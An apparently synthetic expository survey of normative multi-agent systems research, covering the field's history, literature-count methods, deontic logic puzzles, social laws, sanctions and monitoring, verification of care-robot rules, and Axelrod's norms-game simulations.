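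New aims do not prove that the research itself has changed. The organisers of the 2023 workshop presented their emphasis as a response to growing interest. IFAAMAS (2026) explained that the workshop's host conference had added a topic area on generative and agentic AI because "Agentic AI" had become a much-discussed term. Some researchers probably changed their subject in response, while others may only have changed how they described their work.

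The claim that machines must follow norms wherever there are people is more prominent now than for most of the field's history. Much of the earlier work was about keeping a system of programs efficient. That work may still help the designer of a driverless car, but the researchers weren't trying to find out what pedestrians would accept.

### What participants leave out

The same small group organised the early meetings and wrote their history. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen chaired the first symposium, proposed the 2006 definition and introduced the special issues of 2006 and 2008. Van der Torre and Verhagen were still among the organisers at Dagstuhl in 2015. The group's accounts are the best source for what happened, but they centre on the group's own meetings and give less space to researchers in robotics or game theory who studied similar problems without using the field's name.

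Documents of this kind also play down disagreements and setbacks. Boella and colleagues reported the consensus reached in 2007 but not what anyone had objected to. Participants at the 2015 seminar planned a handbook of normative multi-agent systems and hoped to submit it for publication within a year. In April 2018, Villata still described it as forthcoming, without explaining the delay. The organisers in Leiden wrote that the NorMAS community met every year, although the second meeting had come two years after the first.

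Rejected papers and abandoned projects leave little trace. The published volume from Auckland contains nine papers chosen from ten submissions, according to the bookseller Schweitzer. This high acceptance rate suggests that the workshop served more to bring researchers together than to select among papers. The agendas also rarely mention whether a company had used the research, which would be better evidence of the field's influence than a list of possible applications.

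In 2005, 2013 and 2023, researchers in the field wrote that interest in norms was growing, but none gave a figure. The frequency of the COIN workshops does not obviously support their claims. The series ran 23 times in the 14 years to 2019, but has run only once a year since 2020. Researchers may still be publishing more, even if they meet less often.

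## Counting the growth to 2024

No published study appears to count all the papers on normative multi-agent systems. Workshop proceedings are a poor substitute, partly because their publication dates can mislead. For example, one volume published in 2021 contains papers from workshops in both 2017 and 2020. The remaining sources are two literature reviews, one on norm emergence and one on norm identification, and neither shows that its own branch of the field grew.

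### Where the fifteen years come from

The period 2009 to 2024 comes from *Norm mining, identification, and detection* (Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on norm identification. Alcaraz and colleagues searched for research from those years but did not find that it grew over the period. In their introduction, they argue that machines such as driverless cars, assistants and factory robots must follow norms. They mention a significant increase in research over the past decade, but only for computer science and AI in general. They call norm identification a niche and conclude that researchers who study norms are gradually losing interest in it.

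Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues (2014) were more positive in *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems*, writing that the subject had come to interest "many researchers", although very few had studied its literature comprehensively. But this does not show that the number of researchers was rising.

### How the reviewers chose their studies

| | Norm emergence | Norm identification |
|---|---|---|
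| Reviewers | Cordova and colleagues | Alcaraz and colleagues |
| Years covered | 2005 to March 2024 | 2009 to 2024 |
| Databases | Scopus, Web of Science, ACM, IEEE and ScienceDirect, plus a manual search of Google Scholar | IEEE Xplore, ACM Digital Library and Google Scholar |
| Search terms | "Norm emergence", "emergence" or "normative systems", with "artificial intelligence", "computing intelligence" or "agent" | Combinations of "norm identification", "norm mining", "norm detection", "norm discovery", "artificial intelligence" and "multi-agent" |
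| Papers found | 304, or 217 without duplicates | 80 |
| Left after screening titles and abstracts | 83 | 56 |
| Left after closer reading | 39 | 35 |

Cordova and colleagues screened papers for influence as well as topic. They divided each paper's citations by the number of years since its publication and dropped any paper that scored below 1. A paper from 2014 needed ten citations and one from 2022 needed two, but papers from 2023 and 2024 needed none. The rule removed 29 of the 68 papers that were otherwise suitable. Counting the remaining 39 by year would compare only the better-cited older papers with all the recent ones, and could show growth where there was none. Cordova and colleagues sort the studies by approach, type of norm and phase of the life cycle, not by year.

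The search is also hard to repeat. As printed, the query seems to accept any paper that contains "emergence" and "agent", which should match thousands of papers on subjects such as epidemics. It returned only 302, so the actual search was probably narrower.

In 27 of the 39 studies, norms arise purely from the agents' interactions, while the other 12 combine this with some central authority. The review's main finding is that the shape of the social network strongly affects how norms spread. Short paths between agents and a few well-connected agents both help. Norms spread through advisers, role models, repeated interaction, and rewards or punishments. Cordova and colleagues consider emotions important, but only two of the studies in their table of influences include them. They also say researchers have neglected internalisation, although their tables list some form of it for most of the studies.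 Often this is only an agent adjusting its behaviour to rewards.

Alcaraz and colleagues worked with a less clear-cut set of papers, because a Google Scholar search can return a very long list of increasingly irrelevant results. They stopped reading each list after a run of unrelated papers, but they give the length of that run as 15 in one place and 10 in another. At least two reviewers judged each paper, and a third settled the 14 disagreements, rejecting eight of those papers.

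The review excluded work from outside computer science, papers from before 2009, and papers that mention norm identification without presenting a method for it. It also left out posters, demonstrations, doctoral theses, preprints, surveys, duplicates and anything that could not be accessed. When a paper had a longer published version, only the longer one counted. These rules are reasonable for comparing methods, but they make 35 a count of distinct, accessible contributions rather than of everything published. Two of the 35 nevertheless appear in the reference list as preprints, though they may also have been published elsewhere.

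Most of the methods identify norms by watching other agents. This is safe, but an agent can mistake a common habit for a norm, and it may never learn of a prohibition that everybody obeys. An agent can instead learn by trial and error, which means breaking norms to discover them, or by asking other agents, which requires a shared way to communicate about norms. The reviewers found the least work on detecting subgroups with their own norms. None of the methods used audio or video.

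Chapter 4 of Alcaraz's thesis repeats the review's questions, main table and classification of methods to help designers choose one. It leaves out the search procedure and the yearly trend, so it is not an independent count.

### Studies of norm identification per year

Alcaraz and colleagues describe a modest but rising output from 2010 to 2013, around three studies a year from 2014 to 2018, and one or two a year after that. The publication dates in their reference list do not quite match this description:

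| Period | Studies in each year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | 4, 1, 3, 3, 1 | 12 |
| 2015–2019 | 2, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 10 |
| 2020–2024 | 1, 4, 2, 4, 2 | 13 |

By these dates, researchers published an average of 2.0 studies a year from 2014 to 2018 and 2.3 a year from 2019 to 2024. Some of the discrepancy may come from how the reviewers dated papers. One study listed under 2021, for example, comes from the volume that combines the 2017 and 2020 workshops. But moving a few papers by a year or so would not produce a clear rise or fall.

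With so few studies, chance could also hide a large change in the publication rate. If papers appear at random around some underlying rate, that rate could have halved or more than doubled and still produced 12 studies in the first five years and 13 in the last five. The totals also depend heavily on a few people. Moamin Mahmoud and his co-authors wrote six of the 35 studies, all between 2012 and 2016. Tony Savarimuthu and Stephen Cranefield, separately or together, co-wrote another eight. If one small group changed its subject, the whole field could appear to have lost interest.

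The total stayed steady, but the kind of work changed. Only one of the 12 studies from 2010 to 2014 worked mainly from written documents, which were business contracts. From 2020 to 2024, six of the 13 studies extracted norms from legal texts or conversations. The number of other studies, most of them about agents, fell from 11 to seven. These numbers are small too, but they suggest that research on language may have offset a decline in the field's traditional work.

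The evidence that interest has declined is about as weak as the evidence that it has grown. Alcaraz and colleagues infer a loss of interest largely from citation counts, which are much lower for the later studies. But a study from 2012 has had more than a decade to collect citations, while one from 2023 has had two or three years. Dividing each paper's citations by its age, as Cordova and colleagues did, would have made the comparison fairer.

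### Growth in papers and growth in share

Computer science as a whole has grown, so an increase in papers on norms may not mean that norms get a larger share of researchers' attention. Normalisation corrects for this by dividing the number of papers on a subject by the number of papers in a larger field in the same year.

In an invented example, papers on norms rise from 40 in 2009 to 120 in 2024, while all computer science papers double from 200,000 to 400,000:

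- Share in 2009: 40 ÷ 200,000 = 20 per 100,000
- Share in 2024: 120 ÷ 400,000 = 30 per 100,000

Over 15 years, the number of papers on norms triples, but their share of computer science papers rises by only half. This is annual growth of 7.6% (3^(1/15) − 1) in the number of papers and 2.7% (1.5^(1/15) − 1) in their share. If research on norms had only kept pace with computer science, the number of papers would have grown by 4.7% a year.

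The result also depends on which larger field the papers are compared with. Suppose that AI papers in the same example rise from 20,000 to 100,000. Papers on norms then fall from 200 to 120 per 100,000 AI papers. The research has tripled but its share of AI has fallen by 40%, so an advocate and a sceptic could each truthfully report the figure that suits their case.

Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, applied this method to research on software agents that act on the web. They searched OpenAlex, an open database of research publications, for phrases typical of three periods and divided the results by all computer science works, with data up to May 2026:

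| Subject | Highest share per 100,000 works | When |
|---|---|---|
| Languages for communication between agents | 43.6 | 2003 |
| Semantic web services | 142.5 | 2008 |
| "Agentic AI" | 806.6 | January to May 2026 |

These figures show a surge of interest in agents but not in norms, which none of the main searches included. The timing does not fit the claim either, because the share for "agentic AI" was 272.7 in the whole of 2025 and roughly tripled in early 2026, after the fifteen years had ended.

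Normalisation can introduce its own errors. The number of computer science works in OpenAlex nearly doubles between 2001 and 2002, from 154,000 to 294,000, because the database is missing many earlier conference papers. A subject with 100 papers in each year would appear to drop from 65 to 34 per 100,000. Petrova and colleagues therefore compare shares only from 2002 onwards. Anyone counting papers on norms from 2009 to 2024 would need to check for similar changes in coverage, especially because so much of this research appears in workshop and conference volumes.

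### When the words change

Researchers can keep working on a subject under a different name. Savarimuthu and colleagues point out that what agent researchers call norm conformance is called "value alignment" in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Researchers in that field have also often treated reasoning about norms as predicting "moral judgement".

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 papers a year ask how machines can follow people's norms, in 2009 and in 2024 alike:

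| Term used in the paper | 2009 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Norms" | 90 | 40 |
| "Machine ethics" | 10 | 15 |
| "Value alignment" | 0 | 35 |
| "Guardrails" | 0 | 10 |

A search for "norms" would wrongly suggest that research had fallen by more than half, and a search for "value alignment" would wrongly suggest that a new field had appeared.

Searching for all four terms can instead count irrelevant papers. "Guardrails" also refers to filters that stop a chatbot from revealing passwords, "value alignment" can mean fitting a system to one user's preferences, and in mathematics a "norm" is a measure of a vector's length. Even within the field, "norm" covers two rather different literatures. As *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* explains, research on emergence usually deals with implicit norms that agents pick up through interaction, while research on normative systems typically deals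 with explicit rules.

Reading a random sample of each search's results would help correct the counts for irrelevant papers. If a search for "guardrails" found 1,000 papers and only 12 in a sample of 100 were about norms, the best estimate would be 120 relevant papers. Petrova and colleagues took the simpler precaution of running two alternative searches for each period, partly because "agentic AI" became common only in late 2023 and misses earlier work on similar agents. The alternatives confirmed the general pattern, but the share for early 2026 ranged from 680 to 1,444 per 100,000, depending on the search wording.

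Classifying papers by hand can also produce errors. Alcaraz and colleagues state that only two works had used large language models to identify norms, both on legal rules. But their 35 studies include one by Fung and colleagues that, according to Savarimuthu and colleagues, prompts such a model to discover norms in dialogue.

The strongest case for growth comes from this neighbouring research on language. Savarimuthu and colleagues describe a "surge in interest" in social norms among language researchers over the previous five years. They give no yearly count, but they name six human-annotated text collections for training models on norms. They say that agent researchers had not yet built this work into how their agents make decisions. That was starting to change, since three papers from the 2024 COINE workshop, theirs among them, mention language models or ChatGPT in their titles. Whether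 the field grew in the years to 2024 therefore depends partly on whether it includes people who study norms in text and may not know of normative multi-agent systems.

### From papers to use

Even a clear rise in papers would not show that anyone outside research was using the results. Publication and use can move in opposite directions, as they did with the Semantic Web, a plan to label online information so that programs could reason about it. The full plan never came about, and research on semantic web services peaked in 2008 by Petrova and colleagues' measure. Yet by 2016 more than 31% of web pages carried labels from Schema.org, a shared vocabulary that put part of the plan into practice.

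Standards for software agents fared worse. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), founded in 1996, specified how agents should find one another and exchange messages. Developers built working platforms on its specifications, but the open web never widely adopted them. Petrova and colleagues attribute this to FIPA's long, highly structured dialogues, which were a poor match for the web's simple, independent requests. In trials, even agents that met the standards needed additional agreements before they could work together.

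Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (2024) connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (2025) connects them to one another. Both use ordinary web technology. Neither specifies what an agent is obliged or forbidden to do, so their adoption is not evidence that anyone is using research on norms.

Most methods for identifying norms were far from ready to become products. Of the 35 studies that Alcaraz and colleagues reviewed, six reported no experimental results and 13 tested their method only on toy examples, meaning small artificial environments without real data. The other 16 used more sophisticated settings. Studies that did not involve agents were more likely to use real material, such as contracts. One such study produced Norms Miner, a tool that extracts norms from bug reports in open-source software projects. It found 74% of the norms in its test, and 73% of the norms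 it identified were correct. These results are respectable, but they do not show that programmers adopted the tool.

Researchers tend to describe applications as possibilities. In 2024, nearly twenty years after the first symposium, Savarimuthu and colleagues wrote that their proposed agent "could prove useful" for checking compliance with contracts, designing policy and running virtual organisations.

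Legal technology provides better evidence of influence. LegalRuleML, a format for writing legal rules that computers can process, became an official standard of the industry body OASIS in 2021. It can represent obligations, permissions, prohibitions and exceptions, and one of its editors, Guido Governatori, also co-edited the field's 2013 volume. Some of the field's ideas have therefore reached a published standard, although it may not be widely used, and it describes legal documents rather than the behaviour of robots.

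The influence of this research on driverless cars is harder to judge. Waymo's school bus recall showed that its cars have to resolve conflicts between norms, a problem that researchers in the field have studied for decades. But Waymo's engineers may have arrived at their solution independently, and a recall notice would not show where a method came from. Companies also keep much of their software secret, so the lack of public evidence does not prove that they ignored the research. Patents, technical documentation or interviews with engineers would be more informative than another count of papers.

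## Formal models: writing norms down and proving what follows

A format such as LegalRuleML lets a computer store a norm, but the computer also needs a method to work out what follows from it. Researchers have taken such methods from logic, game theory and software engineering. All of them require the designer to state exactly when a norm applies and what counts as breaking it.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition as symbols

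Deontic logic adds three operators to ordinary logic. If *s* stands for "the car stops", then O*s* means that the car ought to stop, P*s* that it may stop, and F*s* that it must not. The first operator is enough to define the other two (¬ means "not"):

- P*s* = ¬O¬*s*. The car may stop if it has no obligation not to.
- F*s* = O¬*s*. Stopping is forbidden if the car ought not to stop.

McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, describe the best-known system, standard deontic logic. It treats O*s* (the car ought to stop) as true if the car stops in every ideal alternative to the actual world, meaning every world where the norms are followed. Under axiom K, if *p* ought to lead to *q*, and *p* ought to happen, then *q* ought to happen. Under axiom D, whatever is obligatory is also permitted, so nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden. The logic has no axiom that obligatory things happen,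 which leaves room for violations.

Most practical norms also have a condition, a deadline and a sanction, as in a library:

| Part of the norm | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | A member borrows a book on day *d* |
| Obligation | O(return the book) |
| Deadline | The end of day *d* + 21 |
| Sanction | If the book is not back by then, O(pay a fine) |

A program can check this norm with a record of loans and a clock. McNamara and Prakken use a similar three-week limit as an example of a constraint that a database should satisfy but can violate.

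The sanction in the last row is an obligation that arises only after a breach, and standard deontic logic handles such obligations badly.

### A duty that arises from a breach

Suppose a driverless car on a motorway has two norms: do not hit the car in front, and if you do hit it, stop. With *h* for "the car hits the one in front" and → for "if … then", they become:

1. O¬*h*
2. *h* → O*s*

If the car hits the one in front, *h* is true, and O*s* follows from the second norm. Combining this with the first norm gives O(¬*h* and *s*), which means the car ought to avoid the collision and also stop. Logicians call this strange but consistent instruction the "pragmatic oddity".

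A third norm makes matters worse. Cars should not stop on a motorway without a reason, so a car that has hit nothing should keep going:

3. O(¬*h* → ¬*s*)

By axiom K, the first and third norms give O¬*s*, so the car ought not to stop. But the second norm and the collision already gave O*s*, and axiom D rules out having both. The norms therefore lead to a contradiction once the car has crashed, even though each is reasonable. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so software that reasoned this way could conclude that the car ought to do any given thing.

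The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the original puzzle, about a man who fails to help his neighbours, in 1963. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains why the obvious repairs fail. One repair is to rewrite the second norm as O(*h* → *s*), but that already follows from O¬*h*. O(*h* → the car speeds away) follows too, so this version would support fleeing as much as stopping. Another is to give up axiom D, which removes the contradiction, but in logics of this type a single pair of conflicting obligations still makes everything both obligatory and forbidden.

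Other solutions change the logic itself. One takes account of time, so that the duty to avoid the collision lapses once it has happened and the duty to stop begins. This works for the car, but not when the breach and the new duty coincide, as in "do not kill, but if you kill, kill gently". Another solution writes the duty to stop as O(*s*/*h*), meaning that stopping is best among the worlds where a collision happens. This avoids the contradiction, but on the usual interpretation the car can't combine this conditional duty with the fact of the collision to derive the unconditional duty to stop that it needs. A third solution separates ideal from actual obligations and gives the car an actual duty to stop, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action.

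### Choosing laws in advance

Social laws rule out troublesome actions in advance, so there is no need to reason about breaches. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) defines a social law as a set of constraints, each of which pairs an action with the conditions under which no agent may take it. For example, a robot may not enter a junction if another robot reached it first.

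A law against all movement would prevent collisions but also stop the robots from doing any work. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore pick out the states that agents may need to reach, such as the loading bays in a warehouse. They call a law useful if every agent in one of these states has a legal plan for reaching any other, whatever the other agents do within the law.

They illustrate this with robots on a square grid of paths. One law makes every robot follow the same winding loop through all the positions. The robots never collide, even if they have no sensors, but on a grid of 100 by 100 a robot might need nearly 10,000 steps to reach a position next to it. A better law requires robots that can detect others one position away. It creates one-way lanes, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, and prescribes a fixed pattern of movement inside each block. On a large grid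 with few robots, a journey as long as one side of the grid takes at most about three times as long as it would on an empty grid.

Shoham and Tennenholtz designed these laws by hand. They also proved that finding a useful law automatically is NP-complete. This means a computer can check a proposed law fairly quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The search is hard because a ban that makes one step of a plan safe may remove an action needed for another. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since 30 possible bans give about a billion combinations and 60 give about a billion billion.

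Designers can still tolerate a slow search, because they need to find a law only once, before the agents start work. The result also concerns the hardest cases, many of which designers can avoid by building agents in a modular way. If a robot's state divides into a few components, such as its location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each component, the time needed to find a law grows much more slowly, as a polynomial in the number of states. When neither approach works, people can write the laws themselves and have a computer check them.

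The problem is harder if the norms must change with circumstances. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a producer that makes one item at a time for two customers who keep ordering. A fixed norm that bars the producer from serving one of them leaves that customer with nothing. Without a norm, the producer might serve the same customer every time. A norm that switches priority after each round guarantees that both get served. Huang and colleagues prove that finding such changing norms is EXPTIME-complete, so every general method takes exponentially long in the worst case.

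A designer may also have several useful laws to choose from. *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) proposes choosing one that constrains the agents as little as possible, which leaves them the most room to adapt if their abilities or goals change.

These laws work only if the agents obey them. Tennenholtz (1998), in *Stable Social Laws*, points out that when different people design the agents, some agents may find it irrational to obey some laws. A warehouse can require its own robots to keep to one-way lanes, but a visiting robot might save time by going the wrong way.

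### How large a sanction must be

A sanction can make obedience worthwhile. Suppose an agent gains *g* by breaking a norm, and the monitor detects the violation with probability *p* and imposes a sanction *s*. On average, breaking the norm is worth *g* − *ps* to the agent, compared with 0 for complying. A self-interested agent therefore complies if:

*p* × *s* > *g*

If an agent gains 5 by breaking a norm and has a 10% chance of being caught, the sanction must exceed 50 to deter it. If the chance falls to 1%, the sanction must exceed 500. San Francisco's parking tickets average about $115, so a 10% chance of a ticket would deter only a company that gained less than $11.50 by parking illegally.

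The formula assumes that the agent knows the odds, cares only about its average result and keeps the gain even if it is caught. If the authority also confiscates the gain, a sanction above 45 is enough in the first example. The formula suits Sifakis's agent, which weighs gains against fines, but not Alcaraz's, which puts norms first.

It also assumes that the authority can collect the fine. Alechina, Halpern and Kash (2016), in *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, note that this may be impossible where agents can leave and return under a new identity. A seller in an online market will open a new account for 2 rather than pay a fine of 50. In such a market, raising the chance of detection may be more practical than raising the fine.

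Enforcing norms requires someone with a reason to monitor. If agents earn money only by catching violators, they have no reason to monitor once everyone complies, and violations become profitable again. Alechina and colleagues designed a mechanism that pays agents in tokens to monitor one another, funded by the fees that agents pay to use the system. In some settings, this leaves no agent with a reason to break the norms; in others, the designer cannot eliminate violations but can make them as rare as desired. The mechanism also worked in simulations with as few as 1,000 agents.

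### Who watches and what they can see

A monitor can be a simple program that moves between a few states. When a member borrows a library book, the monitor starts waiting. It reports compliance if the book comes back by day 21 and a violation if day 22 arrives first. Until then, it gives no verdict. Dastani and colleagues distinguish such run-time checks from checks on a design before anyone uses it. Checking a design requires a formal description of the system, which is often unavailable when the agents have many different owners.

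A central monitor can observe everything, but if it fails, all monitoring stops, and anyone who breaks into it gets all the data. Several monitors can share the work, but they have to exchange information, which can delay detecting violations. If the agents monitor one another, their own interests may conflict with honest reporting. Dastani and colleagues also found that most designs for normative systems treated the monitor as an abstract component that nobody had built.

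Monitors may observe what agents do or only the resulting state of the world. Suppose a delivery robot must not use the passenger lift, and sensors record it on the ground floor at 10:00 and on the third floor at 10:02. If the passenger lift is the only way up, the monitor can infer a violation it did not see. If there is also a goods lift, the monitor can't tell whether the robot broke the rule. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* offers an exhaustive method and a faster, approximate one for reconstructing unobserved actions.

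When a monitor can't distinguish compliance from violation, the designer can add sensors or change the norm to one that the existing sensors can check. A ban on the robot entering the third floor would be easy to enforce, but it would also prevent legitimate deliveries. Dastani and colleagues suggest that in very large systems it may be more realistic to guarantee only a certain probability of detection, which would affect the design of sanctions.

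Penalising innocent agents is unfair and also weakens deterrence. If a monitor catches 10% of violators but also penalises 2% of those who comply, breaking the norm raises the chance of a sanction by only 8 percentage points. To deter an agent that would gain 5 from a violation, the sanction must then exceed 62.5, compared with 50 if the monitor never penalised compliant agents. At 62.5, a compliant agent would lose 1.25 on average each time the norm applied, and might reasonably decide to leave the system.

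### From a principle to a rule

None of these methods turns a principle such as "respect the user's autonomy" into a norm that a robot can follow. The process that Calinescu and colleagues propose covers social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms. It has five stages:

1. Developers list what the agent can sense and do.
2. Lawyers, ethicists, users and engineers turn principles into rules.
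3. Software checks the rules for conflicts and other faults.
4. Engineers build the rules into the agent's training and into guardrails that constrain its actions.
5. Software checks a model of the finished design against the rules.

A project that can't complete a stage returns to an earlier one or ends. Calinescu and colleagues regard cancellation as a good outcome if the alternative is an agent that violates people's norms.

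Their example is a prototype care robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. To turn autonomy into a rule, the group looks for something concrete that can stand in for it, here the user's assent to a call for help. The robot can check for assent through speech recognition. The resulting rule appears as R3 below, next to two others:

| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
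| R1 | It is mealtime | Tell the user within 10 minutes | The user is busy, in which case remind them later |
| R2 | The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | No exception |
| R3 | A person is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | The person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes |

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that such rules govern how a system responds to particular conditions, not its overall goals. Much of their ethical content is in the "unless" clauses, which replace the usual response when another value matters more.

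"Unless" becomes ambiguous when a rule has several exceptions. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), a care robot must open the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. The common logical reading of "*A* unless *B*" as "*A* or *B*" does not settle how two exceptions combine. Calinescu and colleagues use a fixed order in which the outermost exception that applies takes precedence, so the robot opens the curtains for a user who is both undressed and highly distressed. This makes the rule precise, but people still have to decide whether distress should outweigh privacy.

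### Finding rules that conflict

Rules R2 and R3 each seem sensible, but the robot cannot always obey both. If a user falls at 12:00 and refuses help, R3 forbids the robot from calling emergency support until 12:04. If the smoke alarm then sounds at 12:01, R2 requires a call by 12:03. The robot must break one of the rules however engineers program it. Calinescu and colleagues call this a conflict.

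They suggest shortening the ban in R3 to one minute. The robot could then call at 12:01 or later and still meet the deadline in R2. This removes the conflict, but it does not guarantee that every robot will comply. Suppose the alarm sounds at 12:00 and the robot delays calling. If the user falls at 12:01:30 and refuses help, the new ban runs until 12:02:30, half a minute after the deadline in R2. Only a robot that calls promptly after an alarm avoids this problem.

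The shorter ban may not be the best solution either, because the robot still has to wait up to a minute if the smoke alarm goes off just after someone has refused help. A rule that a fire always overrides a refusal would avoid the delay, and Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm priority in their guardrails for the robot. People can use the software to confirm that either change removes the conflict, but they have to choose between the two themselves.

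The first of two complementary tools translates the rules into a formal description of events over time and compares them in pairs. It finds conflicts and also redundancy, where obeying one rule always means obeying another. For example, a rule to call within five minutes of a smoke alarm would add nothing to R2.

The other tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the whole set of rules into logic and checks whether any sequence of events could satisfy it. It found that R3 was too restrictive. An unconscious person can't assent, so the robot could never call for help for them. The solution was to apply the ban only if the person is responsive, which meant giving the robot a new ability to ask "Are you okay?" and listen for an answer.

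*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) tested LEGOS-SLEEC on several case studies, including one with 39 rules for the care robot and one with 19 for a car. The car's rules had 20 exceptions in total, which suggests that much of a norm's content is in its exceptions. The tool either identifies the rules that cause a problem or proves that the set has none of the problems it checks for. According to *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), it presents each diagnosis in readable form because many of the people who write the rules are not programmers.

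Some conflicts arise only when circumstances change while the system is acting. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a system is monitoring a patient outdoors when a new consent profile that does not allow this takes effect. Continuing would violate the patient's consent, but stopping would defeat the goal of monitoring vital signs. LEGOS-SLEEC identified the two rules responsible, so the designers could deal with the conflict before a patient encountered it.

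These tools do not need full deontic logic. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) argues that rules of this form translate into classical logic. A robot can then also use the translated rules while it works to derive its current obligations from what it observes. More complex norms may still need a specialised logic.

### What a proof covers

Even if the rules are consistent, a particular robot may not follow them. In the fifth stage, Calinescu and colleagues consider a design in which engineers accidentally let the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The software compared a model of this design with R3 and produced a counterexample in which a user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. Three minutes pass before the robot abandons the task, and another two before it calls for help, one minute more than the rule allows.

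If the software had checked every case in the model and found no counterexample, it would have proved that the model always follows R3. Testing alone cannot prove this, because a tester may never try a fall at the wrong moment. Once a model is verified, other software can turn it into code automatically, which reduces the risk that a programmer introduces a mistake.

A proof shows only what follows from the rules and the model. If R3 had kept its original exception, the same software could have proved that the robot would never call help for an unconscious person. LEGOS-SLEEC detected that fault only because someone had specified that the robot must be able to help in such cases. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) points out that verification needs precise, consistent and complete requirements, but that it is very difficult to spell out what people find obviously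 reasonable in a given situation. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell when a set of rules and exceptions is sufficient.

A proof also takes the robot's observations as given. The Waymo car in Austin drove past a school bus after a remote worker wrongly answered that the bus had no active signals. A proof that the car always stays stopped when told that a bus's signals are active would have been correct, but it would not have prevented the violation.

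Suppose 1,000 users fall and all would accept help. If the care robot fails to detect 5% of the falls, 50 users never trigger the rule. If it mishears 2% of the other 950 as refusing, it withholds the call from another 19. So 69 people go without the call they wanted, even though the robot followed its rules every time.

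## Simulations and learning experiments

Researchers simulate small artificial societies to study whether a population will adopt a norm on its own, and whether a machine that learns by trial and error will keep to one. A proof can't answer these questions, because it only shows what follows from rules that someone has already written. In a simulation, researchers can change one rule at a time and repeat the experiment, which nobody can do with a real city. But they also have to decide what every act is worth to every agent, and the results can depend heavily on that decision.

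### Axelrod's norms game

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked whether a norm against selfish behaviour could survive if only the group's members enforced it. He simulated 20 agents, each with two traits. Boldness was an agent's readiness to defect, or gain at the others' expense, and vengefulness was the probability that it would punish a defection it saw. Each trait had one of eight values from 0 to 1.

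Whenever an agent had a chance to defect, the computer drew a random probability that any given agent would see the defection. The agent defected if its boldness was higher than this probability. A defector gained 3 and every other agent lost 1. An agent that punished a defector lost 2, and the defector lost 9.

Suppose the chance of being seen is 0.2, the agent's boldness is 0.29 and the others' average vengefulness is 0.5. The agent defects, with these results on average:

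- It gains 3, and the other 19 agents lose 19 between them.
- 19 × 0.2 = 3.8 agents see the defection.
- 3.8 × 0.5 = 1.9 of them punish it, which costs the defector 1.9 × 9 = 17.1.
- The defector ends up with 3 − 17.1 = −14.1.

The agent doesn't do this calculation, but the mistake lowers its chance of being copied. After every four rounds, agents whose total score was at least one standard deviation above the average left two copies, those at least one below left none, and the rest left one. Random mutations then altered a few traits. Agents bold enough to make losses like this one tended to die out.

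Vengeful agents also tended to die out. Each punishment lowered the punisher's score by 2, while agents who did not punish avoided this loss and benefited just as much from any deterrence. As vengefulness fell, defecting became safer. At an average vengefulness of 0.05, defecting raises an agent's expected score whenever the chance of being seen is below 35%. Axelrod's five runs of 100 generations ended in three different ways, but he concluded that the norm would usually collapse.

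He then added a metanorm, which required agents to punish those who failed to punish. If an agent saw a defection and did not punish it, each of the 18 remaining agents could notice, with the same probability as before, and punish that agent at the same rates. In the example above, failing to punish would reduce an agent's payoff by 18 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 9 = 16.2 on average, while punishing the defector would reduce it by only 2. The norm took hold in all five runs, and Axelrod concluded that metanorms could prevent defection if the starting conditions were favourable enough.

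### The same game for a million generations

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both of Axelrod's games and ran each one 1,000 times for up to a million generations, which was not feasible in 1986. The norm almost always collapsed without the metanorm, as Axelrod had predicted. When the metanorm was included, the norm was nearly always in place after 100 generations but usually collapsed in the long run.

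The norm becomes vulnerable when nobody defects, because vengeful and forgiving agents then earn the same payoff and the average level of vengefulness drifts at random. If it happens to be low when defections resume, bold agents prosper and the norm collapses. The few defections that occur are also the ones that hardly anyone can see. If the chance of being seen is 1%, looking away lowers an agent's payoff by only 18 × 0.01 × 9 = 1.62 on average, even when every agent is fully vengeful, while punishing lowers it by 2.

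Small changes to the metanorms game also made a large difference:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Mutations ten times rarer | The norm collapses sooner, and the collapse is more lasting |
| Cost and penalty of punishing non-punishers divided by ten | The norm collapses quickly |
| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | The norm holds in almost all runs |
| Parents chosen by comparing random pairs of agents | The norm collapses quickly and almost certainly |

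Counterintuitively, a greater temptation to defect protects the norm, because more defections mean more chances to catch agents who fail to punish, which keeps vengefulness high. Galan and Izquierdo suggest that a norm may be easier to enforce when agents break it often than when they rarely do. They add that this probably works only if the same trait governs punishing defectors and punishing those who fail to punish them, as it did in Axelrod's game. Otherwise, agents who obeyed the norm but left the punishing to others would do best.

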